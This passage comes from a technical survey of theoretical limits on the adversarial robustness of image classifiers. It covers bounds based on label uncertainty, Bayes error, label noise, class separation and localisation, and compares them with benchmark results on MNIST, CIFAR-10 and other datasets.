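The researchers allowed L to fail for 0.1% of latent vectors, which lowers the bound by 0.1 percentage points. To estimate L, they drew 1,000 latent vectors for each class and compared the image from each vector with images from 2,000 random nearby points. L was around 8 for most of the generated digit classes they report. A single generator for all ten digits had L = 27, because it must also turn one digit into another. At L = 27, the February 2018 theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives no information about MNIST at Euclidean radii below 3.

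They then trained networks on the generated images, so that the bounds applied to the same distribution as the training data. One dataset contained digits, and the other contained images from ten ImageNet-style classes, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Generated data | Euclidean radius | Robust error that the bound forces | Lowest robust error of a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (ordinary error 1.5%) | 1 | 1.8% | 5.2% |
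| | 2 | 2.2% | 16.5% |
| | 3 | 2.8% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet classes (ordinary error 15%) | 1 | 16.5% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 18.2% | 50.9% |
| | 3 | 20.0% | 72.2% |

The ordinary errors in the table are the values used in the bound, chosen to match the most accurate networks.

These estimates can err in either direction. Random neighbours usually miss the direction in which the image changes fastest, so the estimate of L is too low and the bound on robust error too high. Correcting this would widen the gap between the bound and the networks' robust error. But the bound is also calculated as if every latent step changed the image as much as L allows, which makes it too low, so the true minimum for the generated images could be well above it. Generated images may also differ from real ones in important ways.

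To estimate how much too low the bound might be, the researchers attacked the networks using only images that the generator could produce. These attacks succeeded much less often than unrestricted ones. A classifier could make the same errors on generated images and none elsewhere, so the lowest attainable robust error is at most the success rate of the best restricted attack. On the ImageNet classes, the measured success rate of the restricted attacks was fairly close to the theoretical bound.

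Most of the networks' vulnerability on these data thus seems to come from altered images outside the generator's range. The difficulty of the restricted attack weakens this evidence, however. The attack has to search the latent space for an image that is close to the original and that the network misclassifies, and it may miss many such images.

### Error sets that ignore the labels

A classifier that fails whenever one particular pixel is dark would be very robust for its error rate, but nobody expects training to produce it. Zhang and Evans (2021) objected to the whole approach on these grounds in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. The function h depends only on the inputs and the metric, so reassigning every label at random would not change it. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of input, and the set of misclassified inputs may grow faster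 when expanded than the dark-pixel set would.

They proved that for two equally likely, normally distributed classes with the same spread in every direction, the error set that grows least when expanded by a given Euclidean distance is a half-space at the outer end of one class. It contains the inputs farthest from the other class, which are the easiest to label. Suppose the class centres are six standard deviations apart and the classifier mislabels 1% of inputs. If the errors are at the outer end, expanding the error set by two standard deviations raises the failure rate to 24%. If they are the 1% of inputs nearest the boundary between the classes, the same expansion raises it to 37%.

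For images, Zhang and Evans used disagreement between people as a sign of where classifiers are likely to fail. A dataset called CIFAR-10H records how many people chose each label for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 70% of people call a picture a cat, 25% call it a dog and the official label is "cat", the label uncertainty is 0.55. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. Label uncertainty is below 0.1 for more than 80% of the test images and below 0.1 on average, but it averaged between 0.17 and 0.23 among the images that leading robust networks misclassified.

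Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search but also required the error set to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17.

| CIFAR-10 attack | Ordinary error of the set | Highest robust accuracy, labels ignored | Highest robust accuracy, with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value changed by up to 8/255 | about 5% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Each value changed by up to 8/255 | about 8% | about 90% | about 82% |
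| Each value changed by up to 16/255 | about 5% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Euclidean radius 0.5 | about 5% | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Euclidean radius 1.5 | about 5–6% | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The best network they considered had an ordinary error of about 8% and a robust accuracy of 66% at 8/255. The condition reduces the gap between that robust accuracy and the estimated limit from about 24 percentage points to 16. But at an ordinary error of 5%, the condition lowers the limit by only 1.4 points at this radius, barely more than the variation between repeated trials.

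The corrected figures apply only to classifiers whose errors are at least as ambiguous as the condition requires, and a future network might make different errors. Even for classifiers that meet the condition, the search may have missed sets that grow less. It used boxes and balls fitted to 5,000 images, and with the condition removed it did slightly worse than the half-space method. A better search would raise the estimated limit on robust accuracy.

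Ambiguous images cannot fully explain why robust networks are vulnerable, though Zhang and Evans suggest they may explain it better than concentration does. The best network in the comparison failed on 34% of test images under attack, but fewer than 20% of images have a label uncertainty of 0.1 or more. So the network failed under attack on at least 14% of images even though they were clear to people. Letting another robust network decline to answer on the most ambiguous 2% of images raised its robust accuracy only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

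### How robust networks have become

Progress in training gives more direct evidence that the earlier failures were not inherent in the data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A well-known network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The top network, published in 2024 and trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 73.7% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.7%. Robust error on the same test images has fallen from 56% to 26%, so at least about 30 percentage points of the older network's robust error were avoidable.

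No later network on the leaderboard has a higher score, and results from 2026 are lower. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of ordinary and robust accuracy in published networks, reports robust accuracies between 27% and 64% at this radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% with a small network and a fast training method.

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so all of these accuracies may be too high. The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites attacks designed for a particular defence, because new defences may become adapted to the standard test. Such attacks reduced the second-place network's accuracy from 75.3% under AutoAttack to 73.1%, and another network's from 71.3% to 64.2%.

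Zhang and Evans give estimates at this radius for two ordinary error rates, and the leading network's 6.3% falls between them. Under their label condition, the limit on robust accuracy should therefore be between about 82% and 91%, which is 8 to 17 percentage points above the network's own robust accuracy. If labels are ignored, the half-space results put the limit above 90%.

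## 2021 to 2026: certain and uncertain labels compared

Some robust error may be unavoidable because the labels themselves are uncertain. Suppose a blurry photograph shows a cat with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30%. A classifier that has to name one animal will be wrong at least 30% of the time, with or without an attacker. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest ordinary error any classifier can have:

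Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − probability of the most likely label of x).

It is 0 when labels are deterministic, and any unavoidable robust error then comes from inputs that lie close to another class.

Uncertain labels and close classes can both add to robust error at once. If each label in the interval example is wrong with probability 10%, the Bayes error is 10%. A classifier that switches at one half fails on every input within ε of the switch and on 10% of the others, so its robust error is 10% + 1.8ε. At ε = 0.01 that is 11.8%, of which 10 points come from uncertain labels and 1.8 from the closeness of the classes.

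Chowdhury and Urner proved that the lowest robust error equals the Bayes error exactly when some Bayes-optimal classifier gives a constant output throughout the perturbation ball of almost every input. For deterministic labels, this means that the classes are at least 2ε apart, up to borderline cases.

### A ceiling calculated from Bayes error

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) proposed that uncertain labels explain the slow progress on robustness. They studied certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation succeeds. This share cannot exceed the true robust accuracy.

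Their method blurs the data by moving each input to a random point in its perturbation ball and keeping the original label. This convolves the data distribution with the uniform distribution on the ball. They proved that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. The Bayes error of the blurred data is a lower bound on robust error, because the worst perturbation causes at least as much error as a random one.

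To get a stronger upper limit, Zhang and Sun take the most accurate classifier for the blurred data. They count every blurred input within ε of its decision boundary as a failure, add the classifier's ordinary errors on the remaining inputs, and subtract the total from 100%. They calculated this limit for two artificial datasets with two features each (Moons and Chan) and for two image collections, assuming that attackers may change every value by up to ε.

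| Dataset | ε | Bayes error | Bayes error after blurring | Ceiling | Certified accuracy of their network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 8.5% | 9.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 5.4% | 9.7% | below 40% | 32.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3–5% | | about 75% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 3–5% | | 67.5% | 60.1% |

### What the blurring measures

Blurring can create uncertain labels where there were none. In the original interval example, every label is certain and the Bayes error is 0. After blurring, points near one half can come from either side, and the Bayes error is ε/2. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, their blurred versions don't overlap and the Bayes error stays at 0. So when labels are deterministic, any Bayes error after blurring comes only from how close the classes are. Zhang and Sun make a similar point about classes that meet at a boundary.

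Their estimates for images fit this reading. They put the Bayes error at 3% to 5% for the original images but the unavoidable robust error at 25% to 33%, so uncertain labels can account for only a small part of the robust error.

The Bayes error of the blurred data can be a very weak lower limit on robust error. On the interval, the true minimum robust error is 2ε, and the Bayes error is only a quarter of that. On the cube split at x₁ = 1/2, with 3,072 dimensions and a Euclidean attacker, a random perturbation changes x₁ by only about 0.014ε on average. The Bayes error after blurring is therefore also about 0.014ε, while the true minimum is still 2ε.

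The ceiling has the opposite fault, because it can rule out classifiers that exist. Zhang and Sun's formula describes one particular classifier, and others can do better. Chan has two classes, so a classifier that always gives the more common label has a robust accuracy of at least 50% at every radius, which is above the ceiling of less than 40%. This also happens with deterministic labels. In Frank's example where the 10% of inputs around zero are labelled −1, the formula gives an unavoidable error of 15.9% at ε = 1/8, but the true minimum is 10%.

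The CIFAR-10 ceiling also looks too low. Zhang and Sun calculated a ceiling of 67.5% for attacks of radius 2/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) rounds the leading RobustBench network's robust accuracy to 74%, and that is against attacks of radius 8/255, four times as large. The ceiling could be correct only if those attacks missed adversarial examples on at least 6% of the test images.

Part of the problem may be how the researchers estimated the image distributions. They used kernel density estimation, which spreads each example over its surroundings, so classes that are actually separate can overlap in the estimate.

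Slow progress isn't good evidence for a ceiling either. Zhang and Sun cite an increase in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.9% in 2017 to 62.8% in 2023, against attacks that change each colour value by up to 2/255. But *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had already certified 63% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. That guarantee covers the same attacks, because changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length about 0.43. It relies on random sampling and holds with high probability. Training methods are still improving. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gained up to 5.4 percentage points of certified accuracy by changing how a network learns from a more robust one.

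Zhang and Sun also give a stricter limit based on a different definition of robustness, which counts every input with any label uncertainty as a failure. Human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images, so this limit would put accuracy below two thirds even at radius zero. Under the usual definition, an image that 95% of people call a cat adds only 5% of its probability to a good classifier's error.

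In a follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) allowed a classifier to fail on a share κ of each perturbation ball and proved that the ceiling rises with κ. The difference can be very large in high dimension. On the split cube with a Euclidean attacker, allowing failure on 10% of each ball cuts the true labelling's error from 2ε to about 0.05ε, because few points in the ball lie far enough along the first axis to cross the boundary, although an attacker can always choose one of them.

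### Fitting wrongly labelled examples

Even when the true labels are deterministic, some labels in the training data can be wrong. A network that memorizes these wrong labels can still have low ordinary error, since each may affect its predictions only in a tiny region. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that with enough data, memorizing them makes the network vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

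Their theorem has three conditions. There are two classes, and each training label is wrong independently with probability η. The classifier gives every training example the label it came with, including the wrong ones. The training set is also large compared with the number N of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the data. If there are at least

(8N/η)·ln(2N/δ)

training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits them has a robust error of at least 1/4.

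The proof relies on mislabelled training examples inside the balls. One of the two classes has probability at least 1/2. Balls that contain very little of this class together hold at most half of it, so the remaining balls contain inputs of this class with total probability at least 1/4. With enough data, each of these remaining balls contains a mislabelled training example from the class. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so an attacker can move any input of that class in the ball to the mislabelled example, where the classifier predicts the same wrong label.

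If ten balls cover the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 61,000 examples are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. For images, the number of examples is impractically large, because covering all possible MNIST images at ε = 0.2, when an attacker may change every pixel, takes 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes (about 10⁵⁴⁸). The theorem also applies to any part of the data that fewer balls can cover, but the guaranteed error is then only a quarter of that part's probability.

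Paleka and Sanyal showed that no general theorem could be much stronger. They constructed a classifier for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. It fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples, yet its robust error tends to zero as d grows. In 3,072 dimensions, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. The examples are so far apart that small exceptions around the mislabeled ones affect almost no other inputs.

Label noise harms real networks at much smaller sample sizes than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal calculated that the theorem could explain the effect measured on CIFAR-10 only if the images varied in fewer than two dimensions. They attribute the rest of the effect to the kinds of function that networks tend to learn. They also found that human labelling mistakes did less damage than random errors at the same rate.

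This theorem applies only to classifiers that fit the wrong labels. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier with zero robust error exists however noisy the training labels are, but it doesn't fit the training set.

### When the most accurate classifier is nearly the most robust

The true labelling is among the most robust classifiers on the interval, but in other examples the two disagree on half of the data. Chowdhury and Urner's margin rate helps to tell these cases apart. Take a most accurate classifier, and let it give each point outside the support the label of the nearer class. The margin rate Φ(ε) is the probability that this classifier's answer changes somewhere in an input's perturbation ball. (Φ here is not the normal distribution function of earlier sections.)

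Chowdhury and Urner proved that if Φ(ε) is at most τ, then

- the most accurate classifier's robust error is within τ of the minimum
- the most robust classifier's ordinary error is within τ of the minimum
- with deterministic labels, the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction τ of inputs.

When labels are deterministic, the true labelling makes no ordinary errors, so its robust error is Φ(ε), which is at most τ. A most robust classifier does at least as well, so its robust error, and therefore its ordinary error, is also at most τ. Its ordinary errors are exactly the inputs where it disagrees with the true labelling. On the interval at ε = 0.01, the margin rate is 2%, so a most robust classifier disagrees with the true labelling on at most 2% of inputs.

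With uncertain labels, two classifiers can have almost the same error and still disagree widely. Chowdhury and Urner spread inputs evenly over two rectangles, each 1 wide and 2 high, side by side with a gap of 2 between them. If label 1 has probability 51% in the upper half of each rectangle and 49% in the lower half, the most accurate classifier separates upper from lower and has an ordinary error of 49%. At radius 0.02, its boundary puts 2% of inputs at risk, which raises its robust error to 50.02%. A classifier that separates left from right has its boundary in the empty gap, so its robust error is 50%. It is slightly more robust, but it disagrees with the most accurate classifier on half the inputs.

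The printed claim is too broad, though. It covers every radius at which the margin rate is small enough, but in this example the upper–lower classifier is still more robust at every radius below about 0.0196.

Chowdhury and Urner's other example has deterministic labels and a radius that is too large. It again uses two equally likely inputs, say 0 and 1, with different labels. When the radius passes 1/2, the lowest possible robust error jumps from 0 to 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves. They conclude that even a slightly excessive radius can make the classifiers that minimize standard and robust error disagree on half of the probability.

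At that radius they can disagree, but don't have to. A classifier that gives the second label only at exactly 1, and the first label everywhere else, also has a robust error of 1/2, and it labels both inputs correctly. They must disagree only when the radius exceeds 1, the distance between the inputs.

Chowdhury and Urner fit the radius to the data by giving each training example its own ball, with a radius proportional to the distance to the nearest example with a different label. If the radius is at most half that distance, balls with different labels never overlap. In an experiment on two sine curves, they set the radius to two thirds of that distance and added random points from the balls to the training data. This cut a small network's ordinary error from 10.4% to 3.8%. Adding points from balls with a fixed radius of 2 instead raised the error to 20.8%.

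### How far the decision boundary moves

A result from October 2026 appeared to conflict with the rectangle example. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that, for two classes, the region a most robust classifier assigns to a label stays close to the one the most accurate classifier assigns to it. Within any bounded part of the space, the Hausdorff distance between the two regions (the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other) is at most Cε if the accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most C√ε if it has corners.

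Rounding off a corner shortens the boundary, which puts fewer inputs at risk. In two dimensions, cutting a corner back by r reduces robust error in proportion to εr. It also mislabels an area of order r², where one label is more likely than the other by an amount of order r, so it adds error of order r³. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. On a smooth curve such as a circle, moving the whole boundary inwards by r again removes about εr of error but adds about r², so the best shift is of order ε.

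An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 0.9985, so the bound is almost uninformative. The exponents in the new theorem don't depend on d, although the constant C can grow in proportion to d. A version for finite samples needs roughly ε^(−2d) examples when the boundary is smooth, or about 10²⁰ when d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

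The theorem requires the densities of both classes to be continuous, and at least one of them to be positive at every point. At the boundary where the more likely label changes, the two densities must then be equal and positive, so both labels are equally likely there, which rules out deterministic labels. One label must also become more likely than the other at a steady rate as one moves away from the boundary. If c is the lowest such rate, the proof for smooth boundaries gives a C of order 1/c.

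The rectangles violate these conditions, because the probability of label 1 jumps at the boundary and the gap contains no inputs. Even with the jump smoothed and a few inputs in the gap, the two results would not contradict each other. Morris and colleagues fix the distribution first and then bound the shift in terms of ε. Chowdhury and Urner first fix how small the margin rate must be and then choose labels close enough to coin flips for the classifiers to disagree. As labels approach coin flips, c shrinks and C grows, until the bound allows the boundary to move all the way across the data.

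Deterministic labels can behave similarly, although the theorem doesn't cover them. In the example with 10% of inputs labelled −1 around zero, the true boundaries are at ±1/4. For ε below 1/8, the most robust classifier moves each boundary inwards by ε, because +1 inputs are denser than −1 inputs. At ε = 0.05, this gives 2% of inputs the wrong label. Above 1/8, the most robust classifier labels every input +1.

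A small shift in the boundary can still change many labels when the dimension is high. On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, moving a boundary from the equator to height 0.1 changes the label of about 49% of points. The margin rate would be high here because it counts inputs near the boundary, whereas the bound of Morris and colleagues limits only the distance.

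## 2020 to 2026: data for which a robust classifier exists

If the classes in an image collection lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier has zero robust error at radius ε. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in four collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference between corresponding colour values.

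| | Usual radius ε | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Closest training pair, divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Every number in the last column is above 1, so zero robust error is possible on these training images at the usual radii. On CIFAR-10 it would remain possible up to a radius of about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255.

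Yang and colleagues first had to exclude three pictures from Restricted ImageNet that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. With these included, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is zero, and no classifier can label every image correctly. But the duplicates are plainly labelling mistakes, and they would force an error rate of only about one in 86,000.

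### A classifier that changes slowly

Yang and colleagues wrote the nearest-class rule in a form closer to a neural network, which computes a score for each class and picks a label from the scores. For classes at least 2r apart, they defined the score of a class at x as the distance from x to that class, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

The correct class starts with a score of 0 and every other class with a score of at least 2. A perturbation of at most r changes each score by at most 1, so the answer stays correct unless there is a tie.

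The printed theorem does not cover ties, which can occur when the classes are exactly 2r apart. The concentric spheres at perturbation radius 0.15 meet its conditions, but their lowest robust error is 1/2. This does not affect the image collections, where the distances between classes are all well above 2ε.

The scores never change faster than 1/r per unit of distance, so a classifier can be accurate and robust without any abrupt changes. To check that ordinary networks can behave this way, Yang and colleagues trained some on both the training and test images. Accuracy under attack on the test images was 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. This shows that networks can represent a classifier this accurate under attack, but not whether they can learn one from the training images alone.

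### What a finite sample can hide

The theorem requires a gap between the full classes, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that even if the full classes come close together, close images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

Their own check with random labels shows a weakness in this argument. When they reassigned the labels at random, the closest differently labelled training images were 0.231 apart in MNIST and 0.125 apart in CIFAR-10, both still above 2ε. A classifier with zero robust error therefore exists for these randomly labelled training images too, though it would be right on only about 10% of new images.

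The closest pairs of images with different labels are farther apart under the real labels than under random ones, especially in MNIST. But CIFAR-10 images were on average 0.479 from the nearest training image with a different real label and 0.476 from the nearest with a different random label. Most of the measured distance is there because any two photographs are far apart in this metric.

The cube split at x₁ = 1/2 is a more extreme case because its classes touch, yet in a sample of 50,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart. Judged by that sample, the cube would seem four times as well separated as CIFAR-10. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than random points, so a sample probably covers their classes better, but how much better is unknown.

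The gap can also be tested by searching for close pairs outside the collection. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) started from 100 MNIST test images and looked for nearby images that people would read as a different digit. Their automated method took images of other digits, tried small rotations and shifts, and kept the version closest to the test image. They also altered some images by hand. An attempt counted as a success if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new digit.

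| Largest change to any pixel | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The closest differently labelled training images in MNIST are 0.737 apart, but the pairs with an altered digit are at most 0.3 apart. If the altered digits count as possible inputs, zero robust error is impossible for MNIST at every radius above 0.15.

It is debatable whether the altered digits should count as part of the data. Tramèr and colleagues treat the support of the data as smaller than the set of images people can label, because researchers clean and standardize the images in a dataset, and an altered digit might never occur naturally. On that view, the classes may still be far apart, and there may be a robust classifier that labels the altered digits differently from people. One network they tested had a proven robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. Its labels matched people's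 on 60% of the automated alterations and 12% of the handmade ones. Its robust error is low by the corrupted-instance definition, but high by the error-region definition if people's answers define the correct label of every image.

A metric that matched human judgement would remove the conflict. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a metric is as hard as the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour rule that used it would be a perfect classifier.

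### A robust classifier needs a localised class

In 2023, Pal and colleagues studied the volume that classes occupy instead of the distances between them. A class is localised if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and has volume at most C·exp(−an), where n is the dimension, a is a positive rate and C is a constant.

They first called this "concentration". In a 2024 paper on attacks that change a few pixels, Pal and colleagues renamed it "localisation" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, and gave an example of the difference. If a class is spread evenly over a box with side s, shrinking s makes the class more localised but does not change its concentration of measure when distance is the number of coordinates that differ.

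The 2023 theorem assumes that inputs lie in the n-dimensional unit ball and that no perturbation of Euclidean length ε moves an input outside the ball. If some classifier has robust error of at most δ, at least one class is localised with a = ε.

To prove this, we pick a class k on which the classifier's robust error is at most δ. Such a class exists because the overall robust error is an average over classes. Let A be the region the classifier labels k, and let S be the set of points whose whole perturbation ball lies inside A. The classifier is robustly correct on an input of class k exactly when that input lies in S, so S contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of the class.

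It remains to show that S is small. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality concerns the set E + F of all sums of a point in E and a point in F:

Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n).

Take E = S, and let F be the ball of radius ε around the origin. Then E + F lies inside A. The n-th root of F's volume is ε times that of the unit ball, and so at least ε·Vol(A)^(1/n), because A fits inside the unit ball. Therefore

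Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(A)^(1/n),

which rearranges to

Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε)·Vol(A).

In 3,072 dimensions, S has at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the volume of A when ε = 0.01, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹ times when ε = 0.1.

This result is weaker than it appears. No permitted perturbation leaves the unit ball, so all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. Every class is therefore localised at this rate whether or not a robust classifier exists. The classifier improves the result only through the volume of A, which might be a half or a tenth of the ball's volume.

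The 2024 theorem does not have this weakness. It concerns the unit cube and an attacker who may replace up to ε pixel values with anything between 0 and 1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with volume at most

exp(−ε²/n)/(1 − v),

where v is the share of the cube that the classifier gives to that class. The proof uses the same inequality of Talagrand's as the ℓ0 theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. With 3,072 values, of which the attacker may change 300, and v = 1/10, the set has at most 2 parts in 10¹³ of the cube's volume.

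If the classifier gives the same answer everywhere, v is 1 and the theorem implies nothing. Such a classifier can still have low robust error. In an example from the 2023 paper, 95% of images show dogs, so a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5%, however widely the dog images are spread.

For Euclidean attacks on the cube, a similar condition follows from the expansion bound of Shafahi and colleagues. If v is at most 1/2, the set has volume at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). In any dimension, this bound is 0.6% at ε = 1 and 3 parts in 10 million at ε = 2. A robust classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to a class therefore requires that class to occupy little space, but at a fixed radius the space need not shrink exponentially with dimension.

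### Why small classes are not enough

Classes can occupy a tiny volume and still lie right next to each other. A box with side 1/2 in 3,072 dimensions has about 1 part in 10⁹²⁵ of the cube's volume. If the box is cut in half across the first coordinate and each class fills one half evenly, both classes are extremely localised and the labels are deterministic. But this is the interval example on a line half as long, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 4ε for ε up to 1/8, which is 40% at ε = 0.1.

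Pal and colleagues therefore defined strong localisation, which adds a condition about distance. Each class k has a set S_k such that

- S_k holds at least 1 − δ of the probability of class k
- at most γ of the probability of class k lies within 2ε of any other class's set.

They proved that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier outputs k at every point that is within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's set, and it can output any class elsewhere.

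If an input of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from all the other sets, a perturbation of at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so the classifier outputs k. The classifier can fail only on inputs outside S_k, which have probability at most δ, or on inputs within 2ε of another set, which have probability at most γ.

The proof works for any number of classes and, as noted in the 2024 paper, for any metric. It doesn't use the volumes of the sets, so it also applies to two classes that each fill a large part of the space, provided they are far enough apart. The proof is essentially the earlier argument about deleting inputs until the classes are 2ε apart, with δ and γ limiting how much probability is lost.

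The midpoint argument shows that 2ε can't be replaced by ε in the second condition, although Pal and colleagues suspected that a better construction could allow it. Suppose two equally likely inputs with different labels are 1.5ε apart. Each is more than ε from the other, so the weaker condition holds with δ = γ = 0. But an adversary can move either input to their midpoint, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2.

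### Two examples where the classes touch

In the 2023 paper's sphere example, one of two equally likely classes lies within distance 0.1 of a point P, and the other fills the rest of the sphere evenly. At distance θ from P, the inner class has density proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²θ. The points at that distance form a smaller sphere whose size is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²θ. The two factors cancel, so a point from the inner class is equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 0.1.

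The bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about the inner class, because that class has infinite density at P. It also gives none about the outer class, because a sensible classifier assigns far more than half of the sphere to that class.

Pal and colleagues place the decision boundary where the classes meet. In 500 dimensions this gives a robust error of about 5ε, or 5% at ε = 0.01, almost all of it from the inner class.

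Moving the boundary outwards by ε greatly reduces the robust error. The classifier then gives the inner label to everything within 0.1 + ε of P, so no inner input can fail, and an outer input fails only if it is within 0.1 + 2ε of P. At ε = 0.01, that region covers less than 1 part in 10⁴⁶⁰ of the sphere. Even at ε = 0.5, the robust error is below 1 in 10²⁵. Zero is still impossible because the classes touch, but failures would be too rare for anyone to observe.

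In another of their examples, the unavoidable error is larger. The inputs lie in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. One class fills a thin slab around x₁ = 0 and the other a thin slab around x₂ = 0, so the slabs cross. If each slab is 0.001 thick, the construction from the proof gives a robust error of about 2% at ε = 0.01. Swapping the first two coordinates turns one class into the other. Pairing inputs this way shows that no classifier can get below about 0.7%. (The slabs overlap in a very small region, which we can assign to one class to make the labels deterministic.)

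Neither figure depends on the dimension. Each slab has 0.05% of the cube's volume whatever n is, so the classes are not exponentially small. A classifier with low robust error still exists. This doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem, because the data here extend to the edge of the space.

### The argument from human vision

Pal and colleagues motivate their work with an apparent conflict between theorems suggesting that robust classifiers cannot exist and people's ability to recognize photographs despite very small changes to them. If people are robust classifiers, the theorems' assumptions must fail for photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) goes further and calls human vision a proof that classifiers with high robust accuracy are possible, while noting that people also supply the ground truth for the datasets.

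People have high ordinary accuracy by definition, because they supply the labels. They aren't necessarily robust, since a small perturbation could still change a person's answer. Human vision has low robust error only if people would give nearly every image the same label throughout its perturbation ball. No one has searched for perturbations that change people's answers as thoroughly as attacks search for ones that change a network's.

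The argument also depends on the radius. At 8/255 per colour value, most altered photographs look unchanged, so human robust error is plausibly low. Low error is not plausible at larger radii. In one example by Tramèr and colleagues, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. The altered MNIST digits show that people can change their answers at radius 0.3.

Where people are robust, the argument supports the claim that most images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. It supports much weaker conclusions about volume. The 2024 paper infers from human vision that ImageNet is localised, but adds that the values of C, ε and δ for people are unknown.

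People also make mistakes, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6. If handwritten digits were as concentrated as points on a high-dimensional sphere, a small change could turn most digits into ones that people misread. But Pal and colleagues point out that people seem very robust. This agrees with the half-space measurements on MNIST, which found error sets far from most images.

### Measuring localisation in photographs

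In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much space image classes occupy. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed, with 300 photographs of each of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- Food-30, with 500 photographs of each of 30 dishes
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator.

For each class they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation, and drew the smallest box aligned with them that contained every image. If the box has volume V and the images have n colour values, the localisation exponent is

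λ = −ln(V)/n.

The box then has the same volume as a cube with side exp(−λ). At λ = 0, the side spans the full range of each colour value.

A box around fewer than n images is flat in some direction, so it has no volume. At 96 × 96 pixels, n is 27,648, far more than the number of images in any class. The researchers therefore made altered copies of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, until every class had at least 30,000. They also drew boxes around random samples of 35,000 images from each whole dataset.

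| Average λ | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, single classes | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, single classes | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, single classes | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
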